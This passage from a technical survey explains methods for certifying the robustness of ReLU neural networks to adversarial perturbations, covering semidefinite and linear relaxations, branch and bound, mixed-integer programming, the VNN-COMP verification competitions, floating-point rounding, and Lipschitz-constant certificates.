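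The advantage of the weaker bound is that one can train with it. Its SDP maximizes a linear function ⟨M, P⟩ of a matrix P that has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. Here M depends on the weights and D = n + k + 1 is the size of P. For any list of D numbers c,

⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D·λ⁺ + Σᵢ max(cᵢ, 0),

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(c), or 0 if that is negative. To see this, split M into M − diag(c) and diag(c). The first part contributes at most λ⁺ times the sum of P's diagonal, which is at most D, and the second at most the sum of the positive cᵢ. ∎

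Since every c gives a valid bound, training can adjust c and the weights together by gradient descent, without solving an SDP at each step. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units this way. It misclassified 4.2 percent of unperturbed MNIST test images, and the certificate showed that no attack with δ = 0.1 could raise the error above 35 percent. For networks trained in other ways, this kind of certificate was often far too loose to be useful.

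### The ReLU as a quadratic constraint

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, then introduced an SDP that depends on the input. They start from the fact that s = max(0, t) holds exactly when

s ≥ 0, s ≥ t and s(s − t) = 0.

The last condition forces s to be 0 or t, and the other two make it the larger of these. In the SDP, s and t become vectors o and T, and the last condition becomes ⟨o, o − T⟩ = 0, so o lies on the sphere that has the segment from 0 to T as a diameter. The two inequalities require the component of o along u₀ to be at least max(0, ⟨T, u₀⟩), and the sphere limits it to ½(‖T‖ + ⟨T, u₀⟩).

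These are the two expressions in the formula for S(δ). For one hidden layer, this SDP therefore has the same value as that of Awasthi and colleagues, although the two look different. The version with quadratic constraints also works for deeper networks.

The SDP has an advantage over a linear relaxation, which bounds each unit separately, because all the Tᵢ depend on the same vectors uⱼ. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who starts at x* = 0 with budget δ and maximizes the sum of the units max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The true maximum is 2δ. The SDP gives (1 + √2)δ ≈ 2.41δ, and the linear relaxation gives 3δ.

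The gap between the two relaxations grows with dimension. For k helping units with random weights of 1 and −1 on n inputs, and a budget of 1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear relaxation gives a bound of at least kn/2. With very high probability, the SDP bound is at most a constant times k√n + n√k. With 784 inputs and 500 units, the linear bound is at least 196,000 and the SDP bound is at most roughly 32,000. All these units are at their thresholds, so Grothendieck's inequality applies, and the SDP bound is within a factor of 1.783 of the true maximum. Most of the gap therefore comes from looseness in the linear relaxation.

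They also computed certificates for three networks on 1,000 MNIST test images with δ = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of images that PGD made each network misclassify and the percentage that each method failed to certify. The error under the best attack lies between the PGD figure and each of the others.

| Network | PGD | SDP with quadratic constraints | Input-independent SDP | Linear relaxation |
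|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, trained with the input-independent SDP | 15 | 20 | 35 | 97 |
| One hidden layer, trained with a linear relaxation | 18 | 20 | 93 | 22 |
| Three hidden layers, trained against PGD | 9 | 18 | does not apply | 100 |

For the two networks with one hidden layer, only 5 and 2 percent of the images were neither successfully attacked nor certified. The SDP did better on each network than the bound used in training, which is surprising because training should favour that bound. On the first network, the SDP certified 80 percent of images and an exact verifier by Tjeng and Tedrake certified 70 percent. An exact verifier that always finished would certify at least as many of the same images as a relaxation, so this one presumably ran out of time on many of them.

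The drawback is computing time. Each image took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, so 1,000 images would take one such machine 17 days. The input-independent bound took about 8 hours for a whole network.

### When the relaxation is exact

S(δ) equals M(δ) if some optimal solution has every uⱼ parallel to u₀, since the vectors are then just numbers. A single helping unit with output weight 1 shows what this requires. Let R = δ‖w‖₁ be the most that t can change within the budget. If the unit is active at x*, the SDP is exact. If t(0) = −s with s > 0, the SDP is exact for s ≤ R/2, but for larger s its value is

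R²/(4s), compared with a true maximum of max(0, R − s).

For R = 1 and s = 0.8, the SDP gives an upper bound of 0.31 on the unit's output, which can reach only 0.2. At s = 1 the unit cannot switch on, but the SDP bound is 0.25. It therefore makes sense to find the units that cannot switch within the budget and replace them with linear functions before solving the SDP. A linear relaxation is exact for a single unit, so neither method is better in every case.

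*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (R. Y. Zhang, 2020) studies when the SDP with quadratic constraints is exact. It analyzes a least-squares version of the attack, where the attacker tries to bring the outputs of the network's units as close as possible to a target. Zhang splits this problem into a sequence of projections and proves that the certificate is "generally exact" for one hidden layer. With several layers, the certificate is usually conservative.

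The squared distance is what helps here, because it also counts the part of the output vector o that is perpendicular to u₀. A solution that strays from the direction u₀ pays for it, which is not the case when the objective is linear in the outputs. The single unit makes the condition concrete. If R/2 < s < R and the target is a number τ > R − s, the SDP is exact when

τ(2s − R) ≤ s(R − s).

For R = 1 and s = 0.6, this means targets up to 1.2. A linear objective corresponds to a target infinitely far away, so the condition fails for every s > R/2.

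Zhang's result therefore does not imply that the SDP is exact for ordinary attacks on depth-2 networks. The triangle network is a counterexample under both the ℓ∞ and Euclidean norms.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, examine when DeepSDP, a related SDP that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, is exact. They give a condition for a single unit and also study layers whose inputs range over an ellipsoid or a box. For a box, they show that the question reduces to single units if the weight matrix is diagonal. Each unit then depends only on its own input coordinate, so the attack would be easy without an SDP. The box result therefore does not yet cover the networks that need the relaxation.

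### Tightening the bound for the triangle network

For the triangle network, the general SDP bounds the bracket by 3√3·r, and the maximum-cut SDP bounds it by 4.5r. The second bound replaces |zᵢ − zⱼ| with (zᵢ − zⱼ)²/(2r), which is valid only when all units help the attack.

An extra constraint improves both bounds. For any three numbers between −r and r,

z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃ ≥ −r².

The left side is linear in each number separately, so its minimum is at a corner. Its value at each corner is −r² or 3r², so the minimum is −r². Vectors at 120° to each other violate the corresponding constraint on inner products, because their inner products add up to −3r²/2. Ruling out such vectors gives the following bounds on the bracket.

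| Method | Bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Each absolute value separately | 6r | 0.250 |
| General SDP | 3√3·r ≈ 5.20r | 0.289 |
| General SDP with the extra constraint | 2√6·r ≈ 4.90r | 0.306 |
| Maximum cut SDP | 4.5r | 0.333 |
| Maximum cut SDP with the extra constraint | 4r | 0.375 |

The last row is exact because the squared distances between the three vectors add up to at most 6r² + 2r² = 8r², and dividing by 2r gives 4r.

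Such constraints are valid for every network, including those with opposing units, but there are too many to use them all. With 784 inputs there are about 80 million triples, and each gives four constraints with different signs. A practical method would add only those that the current solution violates. Unless P = NP, no selection of constraints can make the program exact for all networks while keeping it small and easy to build.

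### Solving larger programs

Dutta identifies the speed of solving the SDP as the attack's bottleneck. The matrix of inner products between 1,809 vectors has about 1.6 million distinct entries, and a general solver works with all of them. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested the Burer–Monteiro method, which gives each vector only a few coordinates. With five coordinates per vector, the solver would work with about 9,000 numbers.

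Chiu and Zhang developed this idea for certificates in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2023). The smaller problem is no longer convex, so an optimizer may stop at a local maximum, whose value could lie below S(δ) and so would not give a certificate. A certificate has to come from the dual problem. As with the numbers c in the input-independent bound, any choice of multipliers gives a valid upper bound after an eigenvalue computation, and a good low-rank solution suggests which multipliers to try.

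Deeper networks can also cause numerical trouble. Interior-point methods, the usual general solvers for SDPs, rely on a strictly feasible point, one that satisfies every inequality strictly and has a matrix of full rank. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about the loss of such points. With one hidden layer, they exist whenever δ > 0 and every unit has at least one nonzero weight. If the uⱼ are given small, independent components perpendicular to u₀, then no Tᵢ is a multiple of u₀, and the sphere for each output vector contains points that satisfy both inequalities strictly.

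Other recent work aims for the tightness of an SDP relaxation without solving a large SDP. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) brings this tightness to bound propagation, a much faster technique that passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer.

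## Linear relaxations and branching

A semidefinite bound can take minutes per image, which is too slow for most practical verifiers. These verifiers use linear relaxations instead and compensate for the looser bounds by splitting the problem into many smaller ones. For one hidden layer, a short formula gives an upper limit on how loose the linear bound can be.

### A chord for each helping unit

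Let l and u be the smallest and largest values within the budget of the number t that a hidden unit compares with zero. If l ≥ 0, the unit always outputs t, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. Only a unit with l < 0 < u can switch. For such a unit, the triangle relaxation replaces the equation s = max(0, t) with

s ≥ 0, s ≥ t and s ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The last inequality keeps s on or below the chord joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The permitted pairs (t, s) fill a triangle, the smallest convex set containing the graph between l and u.

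One hidden layer makes this simpler in two ways. The interval is exact, because tᵢ(z) = tᵢ(0) + wᵢ·z takes every value from tᵢ(0) − δ‖wᵢ‖₁ to tᵢ(0) + δ‖wᵢ‖₁ and no others. In a deeper network, later units take their inputs from earlier ones, so their intervals come from relaxations and the errors accumulate. Also, the chord matters only for helping units, because a linear program represents opposing units exactly, as before. Maximizing pushes each helping unit up to its chord. The relaxation therefore maximizes

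G(z) = −yc + Σ_helping |aᵢ|·chordᵢ(z) − O(z)

over the cube, where chordᵢ is simply tᵢ or 0 if unit i cannot switch. This function is concave, so a linear program finds its maximum L(δ). Since G is never below g, L(δ) ≥ M(δ), and a negative L(δ) certifies robustness.

How far can L(δ) be from M(δ)? A chord is farthest above the ReLU at t = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|). Adding up over the helping units that can switch gives

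L(δ) − M(δ) ≤ E(δ) = Σ |aᵢ|·uᵢ|lᵢ|/(uᵢ + |lᵢ|).

If no helping unit can switch, the sum is empty and the bound is exact. With R = δ‖wᵢ‖₁ and p = tᵢ(0), the fraction becomes (R² − p²)/(2R). It is R/2 for a unit at its threshold (p = 0) and falls to zero as p approaches R or −R, so units that can barely switch loosen the bound only slightly.

The linear program also suggests an attack. The point ẑ where G is largest lies in the cube, and G exceeds g by at most E(δ) there, so

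L(δ) − E(δ) ≤ g(ẑ) ≤ M(δ) ≤ L(δ).

If L(δ) is greater than E(δ), then ẑ is an adversarial example. Only values of L(δ) from 0 to E(δ) can leave the question open. This does not contradict the hardness of approximation, because E(δ) can be much larger than the score at x*. But halving the budget δ halves every R and, if the values tᵢ(0) are spread evenly around zero, also halves the number of units that can switch, so the total error falls to about a quarter.

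### The triangle network again

At x* = 0 with budget r, each of the six hidden units of the triangle network compares a difference such as z₁ − z₂ with zero, and this difference ranges from −2r to 2r. The chord is t/2 + r. The two units for an edge have opposite values of t, so their chords add up to 2r for every z. The three edges give 6r, and

L(r) = 6r − 3/2,

which certifies every budget below 1/4, as bounding each absolute value separately did. The true maximum of the bracket is 4r. Since G is constant on the cube, every point is an optimal ẑ, and the solution contains no information about where to look for an attack.

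The same network is easier to certify at x* = (0.3, 0, −0.3), where the score is 0.3. The differences between neighbouring coordinates are 0.3, so no unit can switch while r is below 0.15. For those r, the bound is exact and equals 4r − 0.3, so it gives the true robust radius, 0.075.

### Bound propagation

Even linear programs are slow when a verifier has to solve one for every image and every wrong class, but it can get a valid bound without solving any. For an opposing unit that can switch, any line αt with α between 0 and 1 is never above max(0, t). Replacing each such unit with one of these lines, and each helping unit with its chord, gives a linear function of z that is never below g. The maximum of this function over the cube is its value at z = 0 plus δ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, as for a linear classifier.

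Weng and colleagues set α to u/(u − l), the slope of the chord. On small networks, their certified radii were within a factor of two to three of the exact ones, and the computation was more than 10,000 times faster than with Reluplex, the exact verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017. With this slope, opposing units also add error, because their line is parallel to the chord and the ReLU can exceed it by up to the same u|l|/(u + |l|).

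Better slopes can remove this extra error. For each z, the best α is 0 or 1 and reproduces max(0, t) exactly, so L(δ) is the maximum over z of the minimum over the slopes. Since the expression is linear in z and in the slopes separately, the minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped. The smallest bound over all slopes is therefore L(δ). Gradient descent can search for this bound, and stopping at any time gives a valid certificate.

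Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, derived such bounds for deep networks from the dual of the linear program. Computing a bound takes a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, which is fast enough to use in training. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a certified error below 5.8 percent at δ = 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues had reached a certified error of 35 percent at the same δ with a smaller network. On networks of that smaller size, Wong and Kolter got a lower certified error than Raghunathan and colleagues but a higher error on unperturbed images.

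Interval bound propagation takes even less computation, because it keeps only the range of each unit's output. On the triangle network, each of the six units can reach 2r, so the bound is 12r and the certified radius is 1/8. This bound allows z₁ − z₂ and z₂ − z₁ to be positive at the same time, which is impossible. Yet Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, report that certified training had consistently worked better with interval bounds than with tighter relaxations, probably because tighter relaxations make the training problem harder to optimize.

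### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

No method that replaces each ReLU with a convex set based only on that ReLU's input interval can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applies to a large family of linear and dual methods. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound that the family allows.

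The table gives some of their results on MNIST, as percentages of test images. The exact solver ran for at most an hour per problem. The true error under attack lies between the values in the fourth and fifth columns.

| Network and training | δ | Error without attack | Solver found an attack | Solver did not certify | Best linear relaxation did not certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 500 units, against PGD | 0.1 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 30.8 | 60.1 |
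| Two hidden layers of 100 units, against PGD | 0.1 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 61.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units, ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 48.7 | 65.7 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units, against a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 17.2 |

In the first row the intervals are exact, so the chords alone cause the gap. They leave at least 29 percent of the images uncertified even though these images are robust. The last row shows that the gap depends on training as much as on the relaxation. However, training against the relaxation reduces accuracy on unperturbed images at larger budgets. At δ = 0.3, the network misclassified 39 percent of them.

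A single switching unit is enough to cause the problem. On the square where x and y range from 0 to 1, the larger of x and y equals

y + max(0, x − y).

The difference x − y ranges from −1 to 1, so the chord of ReLU(x − y) is (x − y + 1)/2 and the relaxed function is (x + y + 1)/2. Its maximum is 1.5, at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1. The error of 1/2 equals the maximum error given by the formula for E.

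Baader and colleagues prove that no other network for the same function avoids this, whatever its depth or width. Any such network has a point on the line x = y around which every unit either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Near this point they simplify the network step by step, without loosening its triangle bounds, until only a linear function and one unit remain. This simplified network must be the one above, up to a change of scale, and its bound is too high. Convex functions of a single input, however, do have networks with exact triangle bounds.

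### Relaxing several units together

In the example, the unit's output s is x − y when x > y and 0 otherwise. Both are at most 1 − y, so the function s + y is at most 1, which is its exact maximum. The inequality s ≤ 1 − y uses the input y separately, not just the combination x − y, so it is outside the family that Salman and colleagues studied. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops inequalities of this kind and a propagation method that uses them. In its experiments, this method certified more than any method limited to the triangle could.

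These inequalities do not help with the triangle network. At z = 0, the tightest concave bound on max(0, z₁ − z₂) over the cube is r, the average of its values at (r, −r, 0) and (−r, r, 0), so the total bound for the six units is still 6r. Relaxing the units of two edges together does not help either. The corners (r, −r, r) and (−r, r, −r) average to 0, and at both corners z₂ differs from each of the other two coordinates by 2r, so each of the two edges still contributes 2r to the bound. The bound falls to 4r only when the units of all three edges are relaxed together.

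For one hidden layer, relaxing all units jointly is always exact. The joint relaxation is the convex hull of all pairs consisting of a perturbation and the hidden outputs it produces. It is exact because the attacker's objective is linear in the hidden outputs, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. But the hull can need exponentially many inequalities, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can optimize over it for every network.

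With a second hidden layer, even this ideal relaxation can fail. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which the first hidden layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |v₁ − 1| + |v₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every output v that the first layer can produce. A relaxation that treats the layers one at a time has to include (1, 1), where this sum is 0. Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, even for relaxations that handle any fixed fraction below 1 of the layers at once. They checked their proofs in Lean.

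### Branch and bound

To turn a loose bound into an exact verifier, one can split the problem. Take a helping unit that can switch and consider two cases, t ≥ 0 and t ≤ 0. In each case the unit is linear and its chord error disappears. The method then repeats these steps for every open case:

1. Compute the upper bound L. If it is negative, this case contains no attack, so close it.
2. Otherwise evaluate g at the point ẑ where the relaxation is largest. If g(ẑ) > 0, return ẑ as an adversarial example.
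3. Otherwise split on another helping unit.

Step 3 always has a unit to split on unless L and g(ẑ) are both 0, in which case the class of x* determines the answer. The difference L − g(ẑ) is the sum of the chord errors at ẑ, so if it is positive, some unit contributes to it. A natural rule is to split on the unit that contributes most. The bound is exact after at most h splits along any path, where h is the number of helping units that can switch. Opposing units never need splitting in a depth-2 network if the linear program represents them exactly.

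In the triangle network with r = 0.3, the initial bound is 6 × 0.3 − 1.5 = 0.3, although the true maximum is −0.3. Splitting at z₁ = z₂ fixes two hidden units but leaves the bound on the bracket at 6r in both cases. Splitting again at z₂ = z₃ lowers the bound to 4r when z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ or z₃ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₁, which closes those cases. The other two cases, where z₂ is the largest or the smallest coordinate, need a third split. The method solves eleven linear programs in total and ends with six closed cases, one for each ordering of the coordinates.

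A network with ten separate triangles has 30 inputs and 60 hidden units, and its output is a constant minus the sum of all ten brackets. The largest possible sum is 40r, and each triangle whose ordering is not yet fixed adds 2r to the bound. If the network is robust by a margin of less than 2r, the bound can prove robustness in a case only when all ten orderings are fixed. There are 6¹⁰ such cases, about 60 million. A person would instead solve each triangle separately and add up the results, and a relaxation that treats the six units of each triangle jointly does the same without any splits.

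Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over splitting orders, branching with the best layer-by-layer relaxation never takes more cases than branching with a single-unit relaxation, and sometimes takes exponentially fewer. This result compares only the number of cases, and each layer-by-layer relaxation can take far longer to compute. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, exponentially many steps are unavoidable in general.

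### Mixed-integer programming

One can also leave the branching to a general solver. Give each helping unit that can switch a variable σ that must be 0 or 1, and require

s ≥ 0, s ≥ t, s ≤ uσ and s ≤ t − l(1 − σ).

With σ = 1 the constraints force s = t, and with σ = 0 they force s = 0, so the program describes the network exactly. A solver starts by allowing σ to be any number between 0 and 1. Together, the two upper limits on s allow the largest s when they are equal, at σ = (t − l)/(u − l), which gives s ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l). This bound is the chord, so the solver starts from the triangle relaxation. It then branches on σ.

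Tight intervals matter for this method because a larger u or |l| raises the chord. For one hidden layer, the exact intervals are easy to compute. Soltanalian solved programs of this kind for 3SAT networks with 72 to 188 hidden units and found the maximum the theory predicts, up to rounding errors.

Salman and colleagues' solver finished every problem within an hour on the networks trained against a linear relaxation, but often ran out of time on the others. Judging by the formula for E, the first group was probably easier because few helping units could switch, those that could had small output weights, or the score was far from zero. Any of these lets a verifier close cases early.

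When there are few inputs, splitting the cube itself can be better. Halving every side halves each R and therefore shrinks the chord errors, but it produces 2ⁿ smaller cubes for n inputs, which is 32 for five inputs and infeasibly many for 784.

### Verification competitions

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on shared problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75 percent of the time. In 2025, seven tools finished the competition, which had 25 groups of problems. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

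Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 groups. α,β-CROWN won again. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The table shows how widely the problems vary in size.

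| Group | Task | Inputs | Parameters | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision detection | 5 | 13,000 | 186 |
| safeNLP | sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 |
| CORA | image classification | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classification | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | image classification | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 |

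A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change, so few units can switch between active and inactive. The 3SAT networks are much smaller but can be too hard for every exact method.

α,β-CROWN combines the techniques above. The α in its name stands for the slopes that it optimizes, and β for multipliers that account for the splits. In a case where t ≥ 0, adding βt to the bounding function for any β ≥ 0 never lowers it, so the maximum over the whole cube is still a valid bound for that case. This avoids a linear program for each case and lets a graphics processor bound many cases at once. For smaller networks the tool also uses mixed-integer programming. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from programs for logical formulas: when a combination of active and inactive units turns out to be impossible, it records the conflict and skips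 other cases that contain the same combination.

One of the organizers entered SuperSimple to see how many problems simple techniques can already solve. SuperSimple only runs a PGD attack and then bound propagation with optimized slopes, and it came ninth out of 13 in 2026. SobolBox, which came twelfth, searches for the extremes of the output by sampling and local optimization, and may report a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

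### Depth-2 problems inside deep networks

Depth-2 networks also appear as parts of the verification problem for deeper ones. Jordan and colleagues used this in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), whose verifier ZonoDual Froese and colleagues list among the practical heuristics. Two hidden layers are enough to explain the principle. Let F(z) be the list of outputs of the first hidden layer, and let g₂(v) be the attacker's objective as a function of that list. For any list of multipliers λ,

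max over z of g₂(F(z)) ≤ max over z of λ·F(z) + max over v in Z of (g₂(v) − λ·v),

where Z is any set that contains every possible F(z). To prove this, add and subtract λ·F(z) on the left and maximize the two parts separately.

Both problems on the right concern depth-2 networks. In the first, the multipliers λ are the output weights, so a unit adds to the objective if its multiplier is positive and subtracts from it if negative. The second has an extra linear term. Both are NP-hard in general, so ZonoDual relaxes them and adjusts the multipliers to lower the total. It represents sets such as Z with zonotopes, which preserve some of the dependence between units that separate intervals lose.

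Solving the depth-2 problems exactly would not make the method exact. If Z is convex, it contains every average v of possible outputs F(z). For such a v, λ·v is at most the first maximum, so the right side is at least g₂(v). In Mao and colleagues' example with two hidden layers, the point (1, 1) therefore keeps this bound from being exact too, whatever the multipliers.

### Rounding errors

All these certificates concern exact real arithmetic, but both the verifier and the network run on computers that round. Rounding in the verifier is easier to handle. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the search for good slopes does not need to be accurate. Only the final evaluation of the bound has to be reliable, and rounding every step of it upwards is enough. PyRAT's developers say that it guarantees sound floating-point results on a CPU.

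Using a mixed-integer solver requires more care, because it accepts values of σ that are only close to 0 or 1. If it treats 0.000001 as 0 and u is 1,000, a unit that should be inactive can output 0.001.

Covering the network's own rounding requires a margin. Suppose a network with 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden units runs in single precision. The standard error bound for sums of products holds for every order of addition. As long as no number overflows or gets too close to zero for the format, the computed score differs from the exact one by at most about 0.00011 times

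|c| + Σᵢ |aᵢ|·(|bᵢ| + Σⱼ |wᵢⱼxⱼ|).

If the certified bound is below zero by more than the largest value of this error in the cube, no order of addition can change the class. Networks with bad behaviour hidden in rounding errors, like those of Szász and colleagues, rely on large numbers that cancel. These numbers make this sum large, so the certificate would correctly fail.

Counterexamples have a similar problem. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organizers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output misses its constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers do not count the result as evidence against a tool that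 proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference computation also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one machine and invalid on another.

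## Lipschitz constants as certificates

A verifier based on relaxations has to solve a new problem for every input. The Lipschitz constant of a network is a single number that gives a certificate for each input with one division. But it reflects the steepest slope of the score anywhere, even far from the input being certified.

### From the constant to a radius

The Lipschitz constant of f in the ℓ∞ norm is the smallest number L such that

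|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖∞ for all inputs x and x′.

An attack on x* has to change the score by at least |f(x*)|, and a perturbation of size r changes it by at most Lr, so the robust radius is at least |f(x*)|/L. Any upper bound on L also gives a valid certificate, with a smaller radius. A value below L can give a false certificate, so using the largest sampled gradient norm is not enough.

For a depth-2 network, the gradient in a cell is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active units. A linear function with gradient v changes by at most r‖v‖₁ when no coordinate moves by more than r, so L is the largest ‖v‖₁ over all cells. L is at least this large because a short step in the worst direction inside a cell attains that cell's bound. It is no larger because the line from x to x′ passes through finitely many cells, and in each the score changes by at most the largest ‖v‖₁ times the length of the segment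 in that cell.

The same argument works for other norms. If the budget limits the ℓp norm, one measures gradients in the dual norm, ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞.

L depends only on gradients inside cells. At a crease, software must pick a derivative for the ReLU at zero, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) warns that the choice can distort estimates of L. For example, if the software picks 1, the computed gradient of max(0, x) − max(0, −x) at x = 0 is 2, although the function equals x and its gradient is 1.

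In the triangle network, the score is 3/2 − 2(z₁ − z₃) in the cell z₁ > z₂ > z₃. The gradient there is (−2, 0, 2), and the other cells only permute its entries, so L = 4. At z = 0 this certifies a radius of (3/2)/4 = 3/8, which is the exact robust radius. The certificate is exact at every input of this network because the score depends only on the gap between the largest and smallest coordinates, and moving each coordinate by at most r can widen the gap by 2r, or narrow it by 2r if the gap is at least 2r.

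A bound that is easier to compute adds up |aᵢ|·‖wᵢ‖₁ over all units. For the triangle network this gives 6 × 2 = 12 and certifies only 1/8, the same as interval bound propagation. At most three of the six units are active at once, and counting only those lowers the bound to 6. This is still too large because the weight vectors partly cancel. When the active weight vectors are (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1), their norms add up to 6, but their sum is (2, 0, −2), which has norm 4.

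### Computing the constant exactly

Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard. They reduced from minimizing a concave quadratic function over a cube.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the maximum cut networks give a short proof that the Lipschitz constant L is hard to approximate. Let F(z) be the sum of |zᵢ − zⱼ| over the edges of a graph. Then F(x) − F(x′) ≤ F(x − x′), with equality when x′ = 0, so L is the largest value of F on the cube of radius 1, which is twice the maximum cut. By Håstad's theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can then approximate L within any factor below 17/16 unless P = NP.

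Froese and colleagues showed in 2026 that exact computation is NP-hard for every p, and W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. Their proof turns the heights of the spikes in the clique network into slopes. They add an input y that shifts all the other inputs together, so the network computes

h(x, y) = f(x₁ + Ty, …, xₖ + Ty),

where T is again the number of colours plus the number of pairs of colours. A rising node spike has slope 8 in its input and therefore 8T in y. An edge spike has slope 4, but it depends on the sum of two inputs, so it also contributes 8T. If the graph has the required clique, all T spikes rise together just below the clique's labels, and the slope in y is 8T². If it has none, at least one of the T terms is zero at every point. The gradient then has norm at most 8(T − 1)(T + 1) = 8T² − 8, even when one includes the slopes in the other inputs.

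With three colours, these values are 288 and 280, so deciding whether L reaches 288 decides whether the clique exists. Under the exponential time hypothesis, enumerating the cells and comparing their gradients is again optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. In higher dimensions, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) describes the possible gradients with an integer program. Its method, LipMIP, finds the exact ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant over a chosen region but takes exponential time in the worst case.

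### One hidden layer can be approximated, two cannot

The values 288 and 280 differ by less than 3 percent, so the clique proof does not exclude even quite good approximations. With one hidden layer, some approximation is always possible. Suppose the units have k distinct creases. Compute the gradient v₀ in any one cell and, for each crease j, the change uⱼ of the gradient across it. A straight path from the first cell to any other crosses each crease at most once, so

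L ≤ ‖v₀‖ + ‖u₁‖ + … + ‖uₖ‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the dual norm. Each uⱼ is the difference of two gradients, so its norm is at most 2L. The right side is therefore at most (2k + 1)L. For a thousand units this is a poor guarantee, but it is a guarantee, and it holds with both helping and opposing units.

For networks with two hidden layers, it is hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any factor. Let h be a depth-2 network for which it is hard to decide whether h is ever positive. Applying one more ReLU gives max(0, h(x)), which has two hidden layers. If h is never positive, this function is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An approximation within any factor would distinguish these two cases, and so would decide whether h is ever positive.

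Jordan and Dimakis had proved a weaker version in 2020, by a reduction from the maximum independent set problem. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, it rules out approximation within a factor of N^(1−c) for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, for every constant c > 0, where N is the size of the network. The argument with the extra ReLU covers all factors and all p, and Froese and colleagues use it to show that approximation is also W[1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs.

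### Convex networks and the longest sum of vectors

If all output weights are positive, the network computes a convex function, and researchers call it an input-convex neural network. The triangle network is the negative of such a network, up to its constant, so it has the same L. For these networks,

L = the largest ‖Σ_{i in S} aᵢwᵢ‖ over all sets S of hidden units.

Not every set S is an activation pattern, but some activation pattern always attains the maximum length of the sum. Let u be the unit vector in the direction of a longest sum, so that the sum's norm is u·Σaᵢwᵢ. Choosing the units with u·wᵢ > 0 instead gives a sum at least as long, and those units are all active far enough out in the direction u, whatever the biases are.

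Computing L thus means choosing some of the vectors aᵢwᵢ so that their sum is as long as possible. Since these sums include all corners of the zonotope that the vectors generate, the task is also called norm maximization over a zonotope. Its difficulty depends on the norm:

- For an ℓ1 budget, one needs the largest coordinate of any sum. For each coordinate, add up the positive entries and the negative entries separately and keep the larger total.
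- For an ℓ∞ budget, one needs the largest sum of absolute values. For each of the 2ᵈ sign vectors s, add up max(0, s·aᵢwᵢ) over the units, and keep the largest result. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in d.
- For 1 < p < ∞, neither method works, because the dual norm has no short list of directions to check.

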